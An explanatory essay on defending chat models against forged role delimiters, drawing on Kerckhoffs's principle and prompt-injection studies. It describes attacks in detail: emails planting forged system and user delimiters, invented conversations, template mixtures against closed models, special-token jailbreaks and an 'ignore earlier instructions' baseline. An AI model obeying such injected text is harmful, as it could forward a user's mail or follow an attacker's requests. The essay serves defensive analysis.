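# Should AI developers hide, randomize or cryptographically bind role delimiters?

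## How a chat model is told who is speaking

Role delimiters are markers in a chat model's input that show where a message begins or ends and whose message it is. A chat model is a large language model, a program that continues text, trained further to hold conversations. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The model receives the operator's standing instructions, the user's question, its own earlier replies and the text of any web page or email it has fetched as a single stream. Role delimiters are the main way of separating these parts.

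If an attacker can insert text that the model mistakes for a role delimiter, the model may give the attacker's words the same authority as the user's or the operator's. Developers can try to prevent this in several ways, from keeping the delimiters secret to making them impossible for outsiders to write.

### From a list of messages to a sequence of tokens

For example, a company might build an email assistant and write a system message saying that it looks after the user's mailbox and can read, send and forward mail. The user asks for a summary of the latest email. The model calls a tool, a function outside the model that the application runs for it, and the tool returns the email, in which a supplier moves a delivery from Tuesday to Thursday. A good reply is one sentence that mentions the move to Thursday.

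The application stores this exchange as a list of entries, each with a role (system, user, assistant or tool) and some content. The model cannot take in a list, so a chat template converts it into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. *Chat templates*, a documentation page from Hugging Face, which hosts many openly available models, explains that the chat is "still just a sequence of tokens" and that a chat model continues the sequence, as every language model of this type does.

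In rough outline, the email assistant's input starts with the company's instructions, enclosed by markers that open and close the system message. The user's request comes next, also between markers, followed by the model's call to the mail tool and then the email itself, in a section labeled as tool output. The input ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model writes what follows. Hugging Face warns that if the application leaves out this final marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

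Templates differ even between closely related models. Mistral's chat version of Mistral-7B puts an opening and a closing marker around each user message, while Zephyr-7B, built on the same base model, puts a marker naming the speaker before every message. Each performs drastically worse with the wrong markers. *TemplateFuzz* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses Alibaba's Qwen2.5 as an example to split a typical template into five elements: the system message, the user and assistant messages, the role names, the symbols separating sections, and the hint that tells the model to start its reply. "Role delimiter" covers both the role names and the separating symbols, since an attacker would want to imitate the two together.

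Most of these markers are special tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, defines them as vocabulary entries that carry "structural meaning rather than linguistic content". Each special token has its own number, which ordinary text never produces unless software converts the text into that token, on purpose or by mistake. *Inside the Prompt* (Yeung, 2026), an article for the security company HiddenLayer, shows the difference using OpenAI's GPT-4o tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. With special tokens switched on, the opening of a system message becomes three tokens, two of which have numbers above 200,000, outside the usual range for ordinary text. With special tokens switched off, the same characters become thirteen ordinary tokens made up of angle brackets, vertical bars and fragments of words. The word "system" has the same number in both versions,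 because the role's name is an ordinary word even in a genuine system message.

So a careful application first turns the content of every message into ordinary tokens, and only then adds the special tokens around them. If the supplier's email contains the characters of a role delimiter, they become ordinary tokens for punctuation and word fragments, and only the real markers have the special numbers. If software instead joins everything into one string and converts it with special tokens switched on, the delimiter in the email gets the same special numbers as a real one.

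### The order of authority

Role labels matter mainly if the model gives some speakers more weight than others. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that the models of the time gave all speakers roughly equal weight. They proposed training models to give priority to system messages, then to the user, then to the model's own outputs, and last to tool outputs. OpenAI, where they worked, has since added a developer role between system and user, for the company that builds an application on the model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, calls this arrangement a chain of command.

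Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also from OpenAI, give the order an exact form. Start with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and go down the list of roles from the top. Let Cᵢ be the set of responses that the instructions of role i allow. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

Instructions from a lower role may narrow what higher-role instructions leave open, but the model ignores any that contradict them. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the model ignores the user's request.

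This rule alone is not enough for the email assistant. Suppose the email contains an extra line asking the assistant to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. A response that summarizes the email and also forwards the inbox satisfies both the user and the email, so the sets overlap and the rule, read literally, allows the added instruction. Excluding it requires a further assumption, that tool output has no authority to give instructions. Wallace and colleagues built that assumption into their training data by treating every instruction found in a web page or tool result as one to ignore. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, state explicitly that tool outputs supply information for the user's task but "are not independently authorized to issue new instructions". The tool label therefore marks the email as material to work on, beyond giving it the lowest priority, and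 an attacker who can remove that label gains a great deal.

Models learn the order of priority among roles in training, and no code enforces it. Wallace and colleagues used two kinds of training examples. In one, they split a request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, across different roles and trained the model to answer as if it had received the request whole. In the other, they put a hostile instruction at a low level and trained the model to answer as if it had never seen that instruction. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), ordinary chat data reinforce the order, because the model in recorded conversations nearly always does what the system message asks. The paper concludes that correct labeling is a security requirement, because training disposes the model to give more influence to text with a privileged label.

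Better training on roles can therefore make a false label more useful to an attacker, unless the training also covers false labels. One of the held-out attacks tested by Guo and colleagues inserts an invented system message that gives the attacker authority, and their further training made OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini more robust to it. Models across the industry still respect roles unevenly. McCauley and colleagues ran 32 model configurations through 2,688 scenarios and found that, on average, models followed the system message over a conflicting user message in 84.6% of cases, but followed the user over conflicting tool output in only 69.6%. The second figure is the relevant one for the email assistant. The tool output in those tests was correctly labeled, so forged labels could cause additional failures.

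### Who publishes the format

Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, routinely publish their chat templates because users need them to run the models properly. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) lists six models with public templates: Alibaba's Qwen3, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, GLM-4.5 from the Chinese developer Zhipu, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and xAI's Grok-2. It classes the templates of three closed models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, xAI's Grok-3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, as proprietary. Customers of a closed model send their list of messages to the provider, which applies the template on its own servers.

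Harmony, the format OpenAI released with its gpt-oss models, is the most fully documented case. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that special tokens mark the boundaries of messages and that keywords identify each message's author and recipient. Harmony separates the model's output into channels for private reasoning, tool calls and the answer the user sees. The card ranks the roles by authority (system, developer, user, assistant, tool) and prints a complete example of a model's input, including the markers. OpenAI also released the tokenizer, which extends the one it used for GPT-4o and o4-mini.

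OpenAI and xAI thus make the formats of some models public and not others, as does Google, which publishes the weights of its Gemma models. Whether a format is public depends much more on how the company releases the model than on any settled view about whether secrecy helps. The only explanation OpenAI has given concerns upkeep. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company tries to keep "internal token formats" out of its behavior document because such details may change while the intended behavior stays the same, and does not claim that hiding the formats protects anyone.

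Outsiders may know part of a chat template even when it is unpublished. GPT-4o's template is considered proprietary, yet Yeung could print the numbers of its role markers. According to the gpt-oss card, that model's system and developer roles are the same as those in OpenAI's commercial models. An outsider may not know a closed model's exact template, but can often make a decent guess from related open models.

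### Role delimiters and boundary markers

A second kind of marker, the boundary marker, causes much confusion in this debate. Companies that build applications often put boundary markers around text they do not trust, such as a row of quotation marks, a line saying that the email starts here, or a pair of HTML-style tags. The tokenizer treats these markers as ordinary text, just as it would if anyone else typed the same characters.

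Different people control the two layers. Only the model's developer can add a special token to the vocabulary and train the model on what it means. An application builder can invent or change a boundary marker in a minute, but must rely on the model's general reading ability for it to work. A proposal that makes sense for one layer may therefore be useless or impossible for the other. For instance, scrambling the tags around an email does not change the role delimiters.

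How the layers combine depends on where the application puts the email. If the mail tool returns it in a tool section, the role delimiters already label it as untrusted, and a boundary marker adds a second separation within that section. Many simple summarizers instead paste the email into a message that begins with a request to summarize the following text. The role delimiters then label a stranger's words as "user", and only the boundary marker separates the request from the email. Wallace and colleagues advised against this pattern and suggested putting the task in the system message and the third-party text in the user message, so that instruction and data at least have different roles.

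### Prompt injection and the forged delimiter

Prompt injection is an attack in which a model obeys text from a less trusted source as if it came from a more trusted one. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, who might type instructions into a translation service to make it do something else. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants the text in material the model will read later, such as a web page or an email, and the victim is usually the user. A jailbreak, by contrast, tries to get around the safety behavior the developer trained into the model, and need not conflict with anyone's instructions.

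In the email example, the attacker injects the instruction indirectly, by sending the user an email that contains the line about forwarding the inbox. On its own, that line sits in the tool section, where the model has learned to ignore instructions. The attacker can forge delimiters to make the line look like part of a user message. They write something that looks like the end of the tool output, then something that looks like the start of a new user message, then the request. If this works, the model treats the email as finished and the request as coming from the user. One version of the attack by Chang and colleagues goes further and puts an entire invented conversation in the tool output, in which a user and an assistant gradually agree that the harmful step is necessary.

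The same attack works one layer down, against boundary markers. The attacker writes a copy of the closing marker early in the email, so that whatever follows appears to be outside the marked text. Boundary markers are ordinary text, so the copy is identical to the original if the attacker knows which marker the application uses. A copied role delimiter is identical only if the software turns it into the real special token. Otherwise the attack depends on the model mistaking the imitation for the real delimiter. Yeung reports that many models do this to some degree.

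But an attacker may not need to forge markers. *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection* (Willison, 2023) responds to a training course, made in partnership with OpenAI, that recommended boundary markers as a defense. Willison granted that an application could strip copied markers out of the input or generate random ones each time, then tried an attack that left the markers alone. His input contained a few kind sentences about owls, a one-line summary of them, as though the model had already done its job, and a request for a poem about a panda. The model wrote the poem. In the mailbox example, the supplier's email would contain its own summary followed by a new request, and the application's markers would all stay in place.

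Willison's explanation was that the model receives one list of integers, in which the difference between instructions and wrapped text is only one pattern among many. His evidence is a single demonstration on a model from the spring of 2023, about a year before Wallace and colleagues published their training method. It tested boundary markers rather than role delimiters, and it doesn't show how often such attacks work now. It does show that a defense can protect the markers perfectly without protecting the model, so the email assistant may still forward the inbox.

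### Counting successes

Researchers compare defenses by attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Chang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model carries out every step of the planted task. Most of the measurements come from two public test suites.

AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) tests a tool-using model in simulated workplaces, such as a Slack workspace, a travel-booking service and a bank, by hiding hostile instructions in the data the model has to read. It measures both whether the attacks succeed and whether the model completes the user's task, so it can reveal when a defense works by making the assistant useless.

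InjecAgent (Zhan et al., 2024) plants an instruction in one tool's response and checks whether the model acts on it, often by calling another tool. Its attacks either harm the user directly or steal the user's data.

Attack success rates on InjecAgent and AgentDojo can't be compared directly. Chang and colleagues' plain-text injections, which used no forged delimiters, succeeded against Llama 4 Maverick 50.1% of the time on InjecAgent and 1.0% of the time on AgentDojo. A low rate can result from an easy test or a weak attack as well as from a good defense. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defense, is a harder and more informative test.

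### Four ways to protect the markers

The first option is to hide the chat template and its delimiters, so that an attacker has to guess what to imitate. The second is to randomize the delimiters. Trusted software adds a nonce, a random value used once, to the delimiters for each request, so an email written beforehand cannot contain the right ones. The third is to sign each part of the prompt. Trusted software attaches a message authentication code, a short tag computed from the text and a secret key that the attacker does not have. The last is to reserve the delimiters. The developer publishes the format but ensures that only trusted software can place the real delimiters in the input, whatever characters an outsider types.

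Each approach depends on keeping something different from the attacker: a format, a random value, a key or the ability to write certain tokens. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a long-standing rule in cryptography, a system should remain secure even when the opponent knows everything about it except the key.

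## What Kerckhoffs's principle requires

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a professor of German in Paris, complained in *La cryptographie militaire* that French experts were recommending military ciphers that a moderately experienced codebreaker could open in under an hour. He listed six requirements for a better system. It had to be unbreakable in practice, if not in mathematical theory. The system itself could not depend on secrecy, so that the enemy would gain nothing by capturing it. Correspondents had to be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will. For convenience, the system also had to suit the telegraph, need only one operator and be easy to use. Cryptographers now call the second requirement "Kerckhoffs's principle".

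Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean keeping the system's material parts secret, such as its tables, codebooks and machines. The key was separate and stayed secret. He condemned the codebook then in use in the French army because too many people would have to hold a copy. An Austrian cipher grille, a metal plate with holes cut in it, seemed unbreakable to him, but he rejected it too because it depended on secrecy. He wrote that the war ministry should accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighboring countries could copy if they liked.

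Kerckhoffs meant his requirements for a system that many commanders would share indefinitely and could not change quickly. A few people exchanging letters for a short time could use any number of ingenious tricks. A chat template is much closer to the shared system, since a developer trains a model on it and relies on it in every conversation for as long as the model is in service.

Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), gave the idea a mathematical form. He defined a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations T₁, T₂, …, Tₘ, each with a probability of being used. The key i selects the transformation Tᵢ, which turns the message M into the cryptogram E = TᵢM. Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning the whole family and all the probabilities, but not which i was chosen.

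Shannon gave two reasons for assuming that a codebreaker knows the system, even though this may often be untrue. First, uncertainty about the system can count as part of the key. If the codebreaker can't tell which of three types of cipher produced a message, the type is one more thing to guess, with three possible values. Second, he called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because an opponent will eventually find out the system.

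The first answer applies directly to hidden chat templates. Suppose an attacker has studied the open models and thinks that a closed model uses one of eight likely formats. The secret format is then a key with at most three bits of entropy. Once the attacker knows the format, only one possible key remains, and Shannon observed that a system with only one possible key has no secrecy.

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, extended the rule from ciphers to computers in general. Under their principle of open design, protection mechanisms "should not depend on the ignorance of potential attackers" but on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect. Outsiders can then review the mechanism without weakening it, and a skeptical customer can check it before relying on it. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed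 system secret.

### Why security should rest on the key

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many people and machines share a design, so an opponent will sooner or later learn it.
2. Replacing a leaked design is slow and expensive.
3. Replacing a leaked key is quick and cheap.
4. Security should therefore rest on the key alone, so that the system can recover from a leak.

Kerckhoffs could expect leaks even if everyone was loyal. If enough officers carried the secret, the enemy might capture it in any battle one of them fought. It could also be stolen, as when a Spaniard stole the French marshal Suchet's cipher during Napoleon's war in Spain and used it to help his side retake Mequinenza and Lerida. Today, everyone who works on a model or its serving software is in the officers' position. Outsiders can also learn a good deal without their help, as Yeung's printout of GPT-4o's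 marker numbers shows.

When a codebook was compromised, everyone who held it needed a new one. If a chat model's role delimiters leak, the developer has to train the model on new ones and then update all software that writes or reads them. Old copies of the model remain exposed until someone replaces them.

The premise about keys was the weakest in 1883. Some officers argued that a cipher need only hold for three or four hours, since orders soon go out of date and the army could change keys whenever it wished. Kerckhoffs agreed that changing keys was essential, but called it a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on in a long campaign. Software has largely removed this difficulty, because a program can generate a new random value for every request. But changing keys often does not help if an attacker can defeat the mechanism without a key.

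### What the principle leaves open

Kerckhoffs's principle requires a system to stay secure even if its design is published, as long as the key stays secret. It doesn't forbid secrets or require developers to publish their designs, though people sometimes read it that way. Schneier (2002), in *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity*, pointed out that the principle "doesn't speak to actual publication". By his account, the US National Security Agency long kept its ciphers unpublished to avoid giving its expertise to Cold War enemies, even though the ciphers' security did not depend on keeping their designs secret.

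A developer can keep its chat template unpublished without violating Kerckhoffs's principle, provided that reading the template wouldn't let an attacker do something the developer is counting on them not to do. OpenAI leaves token formats out of its behavior document because they change too often, and that reason is compatible with the principle.

Whether to publish is a separate decision. Schneier thought publishing a design is worthwhile when outsiders can evaluate it and others on the same side need to build something similar. Ciphers meet both conditions. Missile guidance fails the second, because hardly anyone except potential enemies would use the information. Chat templates seem closer to ciphers, because many researchers test them and every developer of a chat model has to solve the same problem.

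### Obscurity as an extra layer

Security specialists use "security through obscurity" as an insult for systems that rely on a hidden design. Eugene Spafford, who helped to popularize the phrase, came to think that people were misusing it. In *Security Through Obscurity*, an essay on the site of CERIAS, a research center at Purdue University, he argued that hiding details makes an attack more laborious and more likely to be noticed, because an attacker who doesn't know the design has to probe it, and the probing can alert defenders. Saltzer and Schroeder had recorded a similar view among people used to military security, who accepted that a mechanism shouldn't depend on attackers' ignorance of its design but wanted to keep the design secret anyway, to make breaking in harder.

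This argument is reasonable and partly carries over to chat models. An attacker who has to guess a template may send many failed imitations, and a provider that logs them has a chance to act before one works. Spafford still called a defense brittle if no other defense backed it up, and said vendors should not make secrecy their main protection.

The extra layer is worth less the more often attackers can try. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, compared a hidden defense to a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser may well fall in, but anyone who survives or watches from behind can tell others where the pit is, and then it catches nobody. Swire thought computer systems mostly face repeated attacks by people who share what they learn. Chat models fit that description well, because an attacker can open an account, experiment for days in their own conversations,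 and post the results.

Swire allowed two exceptions. The first is for monitoring, which can stay secret longer than barriers can because a hidden camera, unlike a pit, does not reveal itself when it works. A provider therefore has a better reason to conceal how it detects attacks than to conceal its role delimiters. The second is for a defender who fills in old pits and digs new ones at random between attacks, which makes the trespassers' map useless. Randomizing delimiters is an attempt to make what attackers learned from earlier attacks useless in the same way.

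Keeping outsiders away also has drawbacks. Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, argued that hiding weaknesses makes people less likely to repair them and attackers more likely to exploit them. Attackers gain status by sharing what they find, so knowledge spreads quickly among them, while defenders who keep quiet learn little from one another. Schneier could not name any cipher designed in secret that outsiders had examined without finding flaws. But publication doesn't guarantee review. In a comment on Spafford's essay, the computer scientist Simson Garfinkel noted that open source code is safer only if people audit it and somebody fixes what they find.

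Secrecy can also mislead the defender. Schneier (2003), in *Internet Shield*, wrote that it mostly contributes to "a false feeling of security". For a chat template, this seems to be the more serious problem, because customers of a closed model never need to see the template and hiding it barely inconveniences them. A developer who feels safe may not bother to stop outside text from turning into real special tokens. Hiding the format is acceptable as an extra protection as long as every other protection is built as though the format were public.

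### When a secret counts as a key

The argument for keys suggests a test that separates a real key from a design detail that merely happens to be secret. A secret is a key if

- its owner draws it at random from a large set of values,
- its owner can replace it cheaply, and
- a mechanism checks it and rejects every wrong value.

The first condition lets a developer calculate the risk. If there are N equally likely values, an attacker with q different guesses succeeds with probability q/N. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of a four-letter password, with 26⁴ = 456,976 possible values. That might be enough against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer making a million guesses a second would try them all in under half a second. With 128 random bits, the same computer working for a year would have a chance of about 1 in 10²⁵. In another comment on Spafford's essay, from 2008,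 the computer scientist Ed Felten argued for hiding keys rather than algorithms because one can calculate the odds of guessing a random key but has no hope of doing so for an algorithm.

A secret delimiter has to be chosen at random because people choose predictably. Saltzer and Schroeder cited a study of some 300 self-chosen passwords, more than half of which were easy to guess. Chat formats have the same weakness, since developers pick them for convenience and borrow from one another.

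Cheap replacement limits the damage from a leak, for the reasons Kerckhoffs gave. The remaining condition is easy to overlook, because ordinary software satisfies it without effort. A program that compares two strings accepts an exact match and nothing else. Suppose instead that the checker treats a wrong value as right with probability f. A single blind guess then succeeds with probability

1/N + (1 − 1/N) f.

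A larger N can make the attack as hard as one likes only if f is zero. If f is 1%, no value of N brings the probability of success below 1%, and an attacker with 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, has a comparable problem. It has more than 10²⁶ keys, yet Shannon calculated that about thirty letters of ciphertext are normally enough to determine the message, because the cipher preserves the patterns of English.

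A language model is a poor checker in this sense. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says in its guidance *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data in a prompt. *Tensor Trust* (2023) collected many examples from an online game in which players told a model to grant access only to someone who typed the right password. Other players tried to get in without the password or to make the model reveal it. One defender forbade the model to put the password into poems, chat logs or programs in a long list of programming languages, instructions that a line of code comparing two strings would not need.

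Models are also bad at keeping the secrets they are supposed to check. The title of *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) gives its main finding. In one exchange, the model MiniMax-M1 refused to repeat its system message because that would expose a secret code, but included the code in its refusal.

### The test applied to four proposals

| Proposal | Random, from a large set | Cheap to replace | Checker rejects every wrong value |
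|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed secret role token, learned in training | Possible | No | No, if the model checks |
| Fresh random marker for each request | Yes | Yes | Only if code checks |
| MAC on each message | Yes (its key) | Yes | Only if code checks |
| Public reserved token | No secret | No secret | No secret |

A developer could use a long random string that nobody would guess as a fixed role token. But the model has to learn the token's meaning in training, so changing the token requires more training. As with a codebook, one leak exposes every conversation with that model until the developer replaces the token. Secrecy adds little if the software already stops outside text from becoming the token, because an attacker who knows the token still can't write it. If the software doesn't stop this, secrecy is the only protection.

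Generating a fresh marker for each request meets the replacement requirement much better. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026), which proposes such markers, assumes that the attacker knows how the application builds its prompts and may extract a marker from one reply. That marker won't work for the next request, which uses a new one.

Code can check for the marker exactly, for instance by rejecting any email that already contains it. But whether the model obeys a line in the email is determined inside the model, not by comparing strings. Willison's request for a panda poem, for example, succeeded without a copied marker. In the formula, the marker makes N enormous but doesn't change f, which depends on the model's training.

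Message authentication codes have the same division. If code checks the tag, it recomputes the tag from the message and the secret key, and rejects the message if the two tags differ. Changing one word of the message makes the old tag invalid, and a blind guess at an n-bit tag succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The key never has to enter the prompt, and the operator can change it at any time. This method meets all three conditions about as well as any can.

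If the model itself checks the tag, it needs the key, either in its input or in its trained parameters. A key in the input is as exposed as the codes that models leaked from their system prompts, while one in the parameters is as hard to replace as a fixed role token. The model would also have to do an exact calculation every time and let the result overrule whatever the text seems to be. It could call a program to verify the tag, but then the program would be doing the checking.

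In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an attacker that learned from each round of replies defeated every defense that relied on the model, including delimiters, although most had looked strong after 25 rounds. The paper recommends enforcing security boundaries in application code.

### Restricting who can write

Everyone may know a public reserved token's name and number, so an attacker has no secret to guess. The protection is a write restriction, which limits who can put the token into the input. If the supplier types the token's characters into an email, a careful application won't convert them into the token.

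Computers have long worked this way. Saltzer and Schroeder described a processor with a register that determines which part of memory a program may use. A program can change the register only while a single "privileged" bit is on, and the hardware turns that bit on only when it hands control to a trusted supervisor program. This restriction on setting the bit can separate all the programs on the machine, even though the bit would be worthless as a secret because it has only two possible values. In their glossary, Saltzer and Schroeder similarly distinguish a password, which is a secret string, from a capability, which is an "unforgeable ticket".

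The telephone network moved from protection that depended on secrecy to protection that did not. Its switches once took commands as tones on the same line that carried the caller's voice, so people who could whistle the right notes could control them. Schneier (2024) recalled in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* that the problem lasted until the 1980s, when the phone system adopted Signaling System 7, which sent the commands over a separate channel. After that, callers who knew the tones could no longer use them to control the switches.

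Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form that asks for, say, a name. Programmers solved it with parameterized queries rather than by recognizing malicious input. These queries fix the structure of a command before adding the user's text, so the database cannot read the text as part of the command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the phrase "detection lost and structure won" to sum up several such episodes.

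Some work on prompt injection now starts by assuming limits on what an attacker can modify. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) assumes an attacker who knows the prompt format and even the numerical values that represent the defense's special tokens inside the model, but cannot modify them. Like Shannon, the paper assumes that the attacker knows the system, but its defense does not depend on a secret key.

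A write restriction has to cover every route into the input. Saltzer and Schroeder described this problem with plastic identity cards. A card may be hard to copy, but a machine turns it into a stream of bits when reading it. An intruder on the line can send the same bits without having the card, so the bits may have to be secret after all. A reserved token is likewise only a number in a sequence. Anyone can forge it if they can write numbers directly into that sequence or if their text passes through a tokenizer with special tokens enabled.

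Even a complete restriction gives less protection here than it gave the telephone network. Once the network's commands moved to a separate channel, no equipment responded to commands in the caller's audio. A language model reads both the email and the tokens around it, and may obey a sentence with no special token near it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* includes a table of past confusions between commands and data, which gives a fix for each of the older ones and lists prompt injection as open.

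## Keeping the format secret

A developer that keeps its chat template unpublished hopes that attackers cannot copy role delimiters they have never seen. This works against one kind of jailbreak, studied in *MetaBreak* (Zhu, Xiang et al., 2025), in which a user types special tokens into a chatbot so that the model treats part of the user's message as the start of its own reply. If that text agrees to a harmful request, the model tends to continue the reply. The user has to know which special tokens the model uses, so Zhu and colleagues consider the attack infeasible against chatbots that run on closed models.

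Knowing a model's special tokens can make it much easier to get the model to comply with unsafe requests. The researchers took 440 unsafe requests on 44 topics from a public collection called SorryBench and tried them on Poe, a website that offers models from many developers. Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1-405B complied with 13.6% of the requests when asked directly and 94.1% when the researchers added special tokens.

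Attackers also lose a fallback when the model is closed. Some services delete special tokens from users' messages. On open-weight models, Zhu and colleagues got around this by substituting ordinary tokens with nearly the same vector, a list of numbers the model learns in training. An attacker can't look up those vectors in a closed model. But this obstacle comes from hiding the weights, so it would remain even if the developer published the template.

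### What an exact copy is worth

Chang and colleagues measured how much more often a prompt injection succeeds when it uses the right delimiters. Their attacker controls only what a tool returns and sees neither the user's request nor the system message. The baseline injection was a plain-text line telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, followed by the harmful instruction. Their attack, ChatInject, keeps the same words but puts the first line inside forged system delimiters and the harmful instruction inside forged user delimiters, so any difference in success comes from the delimiters.

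ChatInject first targeted six open models, using each model's own public template. The average attack success rate rose from 15.1% with plain injections to 45.9% on InjecAgent, and from 5.2% to 32.1% on AgentDojo. The attacks also disrupted the user's work. Qwen3 completed 80.7% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without an attack, 50.9% during plain injections and 28.3% during ChatInject.

For the version of the attack that used an invented conversation, GPT-4.1 wrote seven turns for each harmful instruction. When plain speaker names marked the turns, this version succeeded 7.7% of the time on InjecAgent, about half as often as the blunt instruction. It succeeded 52.3% of the time when the turns were in the target model's own template, which led the model to treat them as a real conversation.

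The benefit varied with the template. Grok-2's rate on InjecAgent barely changed, rising from 16.5% to 17.7%. Its template has only a light separator between turns, and Chang and colleagues think this gives a forged section less authority than explicit delimiters do.

These results assume that the attacker knows the template. To test what happens otherwise, the researchers attacked each open model with the other models' templates, and some of the results are good evidence for secrecy. On InjecAgent, attacks on GLM-4.5 succeeded in 57.2% of cases with its own template and in at most 0.3% with other models' templates. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 14.1% and at most 0.5%. Against Llama 4 Maverick, other models' templates were less effective than plain text, succeeding between 14.0% and 40.5% of the time, compared with 50.1%.

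Against Kimi K2, the model's own template succeeded 67.3% of the time, but Qwen3's template also succeeded 53.7% of the time and Llama 4's 40.4%, compared with 15.6% for plain text. Keeping the template secret would therefore have protected Kimi K2 rather poorly, although it would have protected GLM-4.5 quite well, and a developer might not have known in advance which case applied.

### Borrowed templates against closed models

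Chang and colleagues then tested three closed models, GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They did not have these models' templates, so they used those of the six open models, plus that of Google's open-weight Gemma 3. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

| Target | Plain text | Qwen3 | gpt-oss | Llama 4 | GLM-4.5 | Kimi K2 | Grok-2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
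| **InjecAgent** | | | | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 9.6 | 31.7 | 23.6 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 22.9 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| Grok-3 | 2.3 | 29.8 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 2.4 | 21.7 | 19.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.4 | 27.4 | 14.3 | 6.8 | 7.8 | 14.5 | 9.9 | 20.2 |
| **AgentDojo** | | | | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 6.4 | 27.3 | 40.1 | 9.8 | 5.4 | 31.4 | 2.6 | 7.2 |
| Grok-3 | 8.2 | 33.2 | 10.8 | 19.5 | 19.0 | 22.6 | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.2 | 10.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 7.3 | 1.5 | 10.3 |

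Attacks with borrowed delimiters succeeded more often than plain-text attacks in 31 of the 42 combinations. The largest increase was on InjecAgent, where the attack success rate rose from 2.3% to 50.9% for Grok-3. GPT-4o's rate on the same tests rose from 9.6% to 31.7%. Results for Gemini 2.5 Pro were less consistent, with its rate rising from 1.4% to as much as 27.4% on InjecAgent but from 8.2% to at most 10.3% on AgentDojo, where five of the seven templates succeeded less often than plain text.

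Picking the best template after the fact slightly overstates the attacker's success. An attacker who chose among the seven at random would still have beaten plain text in five of the six rows, though sometimes only narrowly. On InjecAgent, the average would have been 12.6% for GPT-4o, compared with 9.6% for plain text, and 20.1% for Grok-3, compared with 2.3%. Anyone with an ordinary account can also try all seven templates in an afternoon, so an attacker doesn't have to settle for one random choice.

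An attacker could also make an informed guess about the format. On AgentDojo, each closed model was most vulnerable to the template of an open model from the same company, although Gemma 3's template barely outperformed Qwen3's against Gemini. The pattern did not hold on InjecAgent, where GPT-4o and Gemini were most vulnerable to Qwen3's template and Grok-3 to a Google model's.

Chang and colleagues explain these results by similarity between templates. To measure it, they strung together a template's role markers and fed them to a model. They then averaged the vectors h₁, …, h_L that the model's last layer produced for the L tokens:

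P(T) = (h₁ + … + h_L) / L

The similarity of templates T and T′ is the cosine of the angle between their averages:

sim(T, T′) = P(T) · P(T′) / (‖P(T)‖ ‖P(T′)‖)

The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point the same way. The researchers computed similarities on smaller relatives of Qwen3, gpt-oss and Llama 4, then compared them with attack success rates on AgentDojo. Attacks using more similar templates succeeded more often. Attacks on Qwen3 succeeded in 47.0% of cases with the template most like its own, Kimi K2's, and in 19.2% with the least similar, Grok-2's.

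If this explanation is right, an attacker only needs a template similar to the hidden one. Successful attacks would also reveal information about the hidden template, since Chang and colleagues treat a high transfer rate as a sign that two templates are similar. Outsiders can't check that similarity directly for closed models. Some of the attacks may have worked just because the text looked like a conversation. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that models infer a speaker's role from a passage's style even when the tags contradict it.

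An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent runs on can combine templates. In ChatInject's mixture of templates, each forged delimiter strings together the corresponding delimiters from every candidate template. Chang and colleagues tested mixtures on Qwen3, gpt-oss and Llama 4, five times each, with the templates in a different random order each time. The mixtures beat plain text on all three models and gave steadier results than a single template chosen at random. Putting the templates most like the target's first helped, and adding more templates did little harm.

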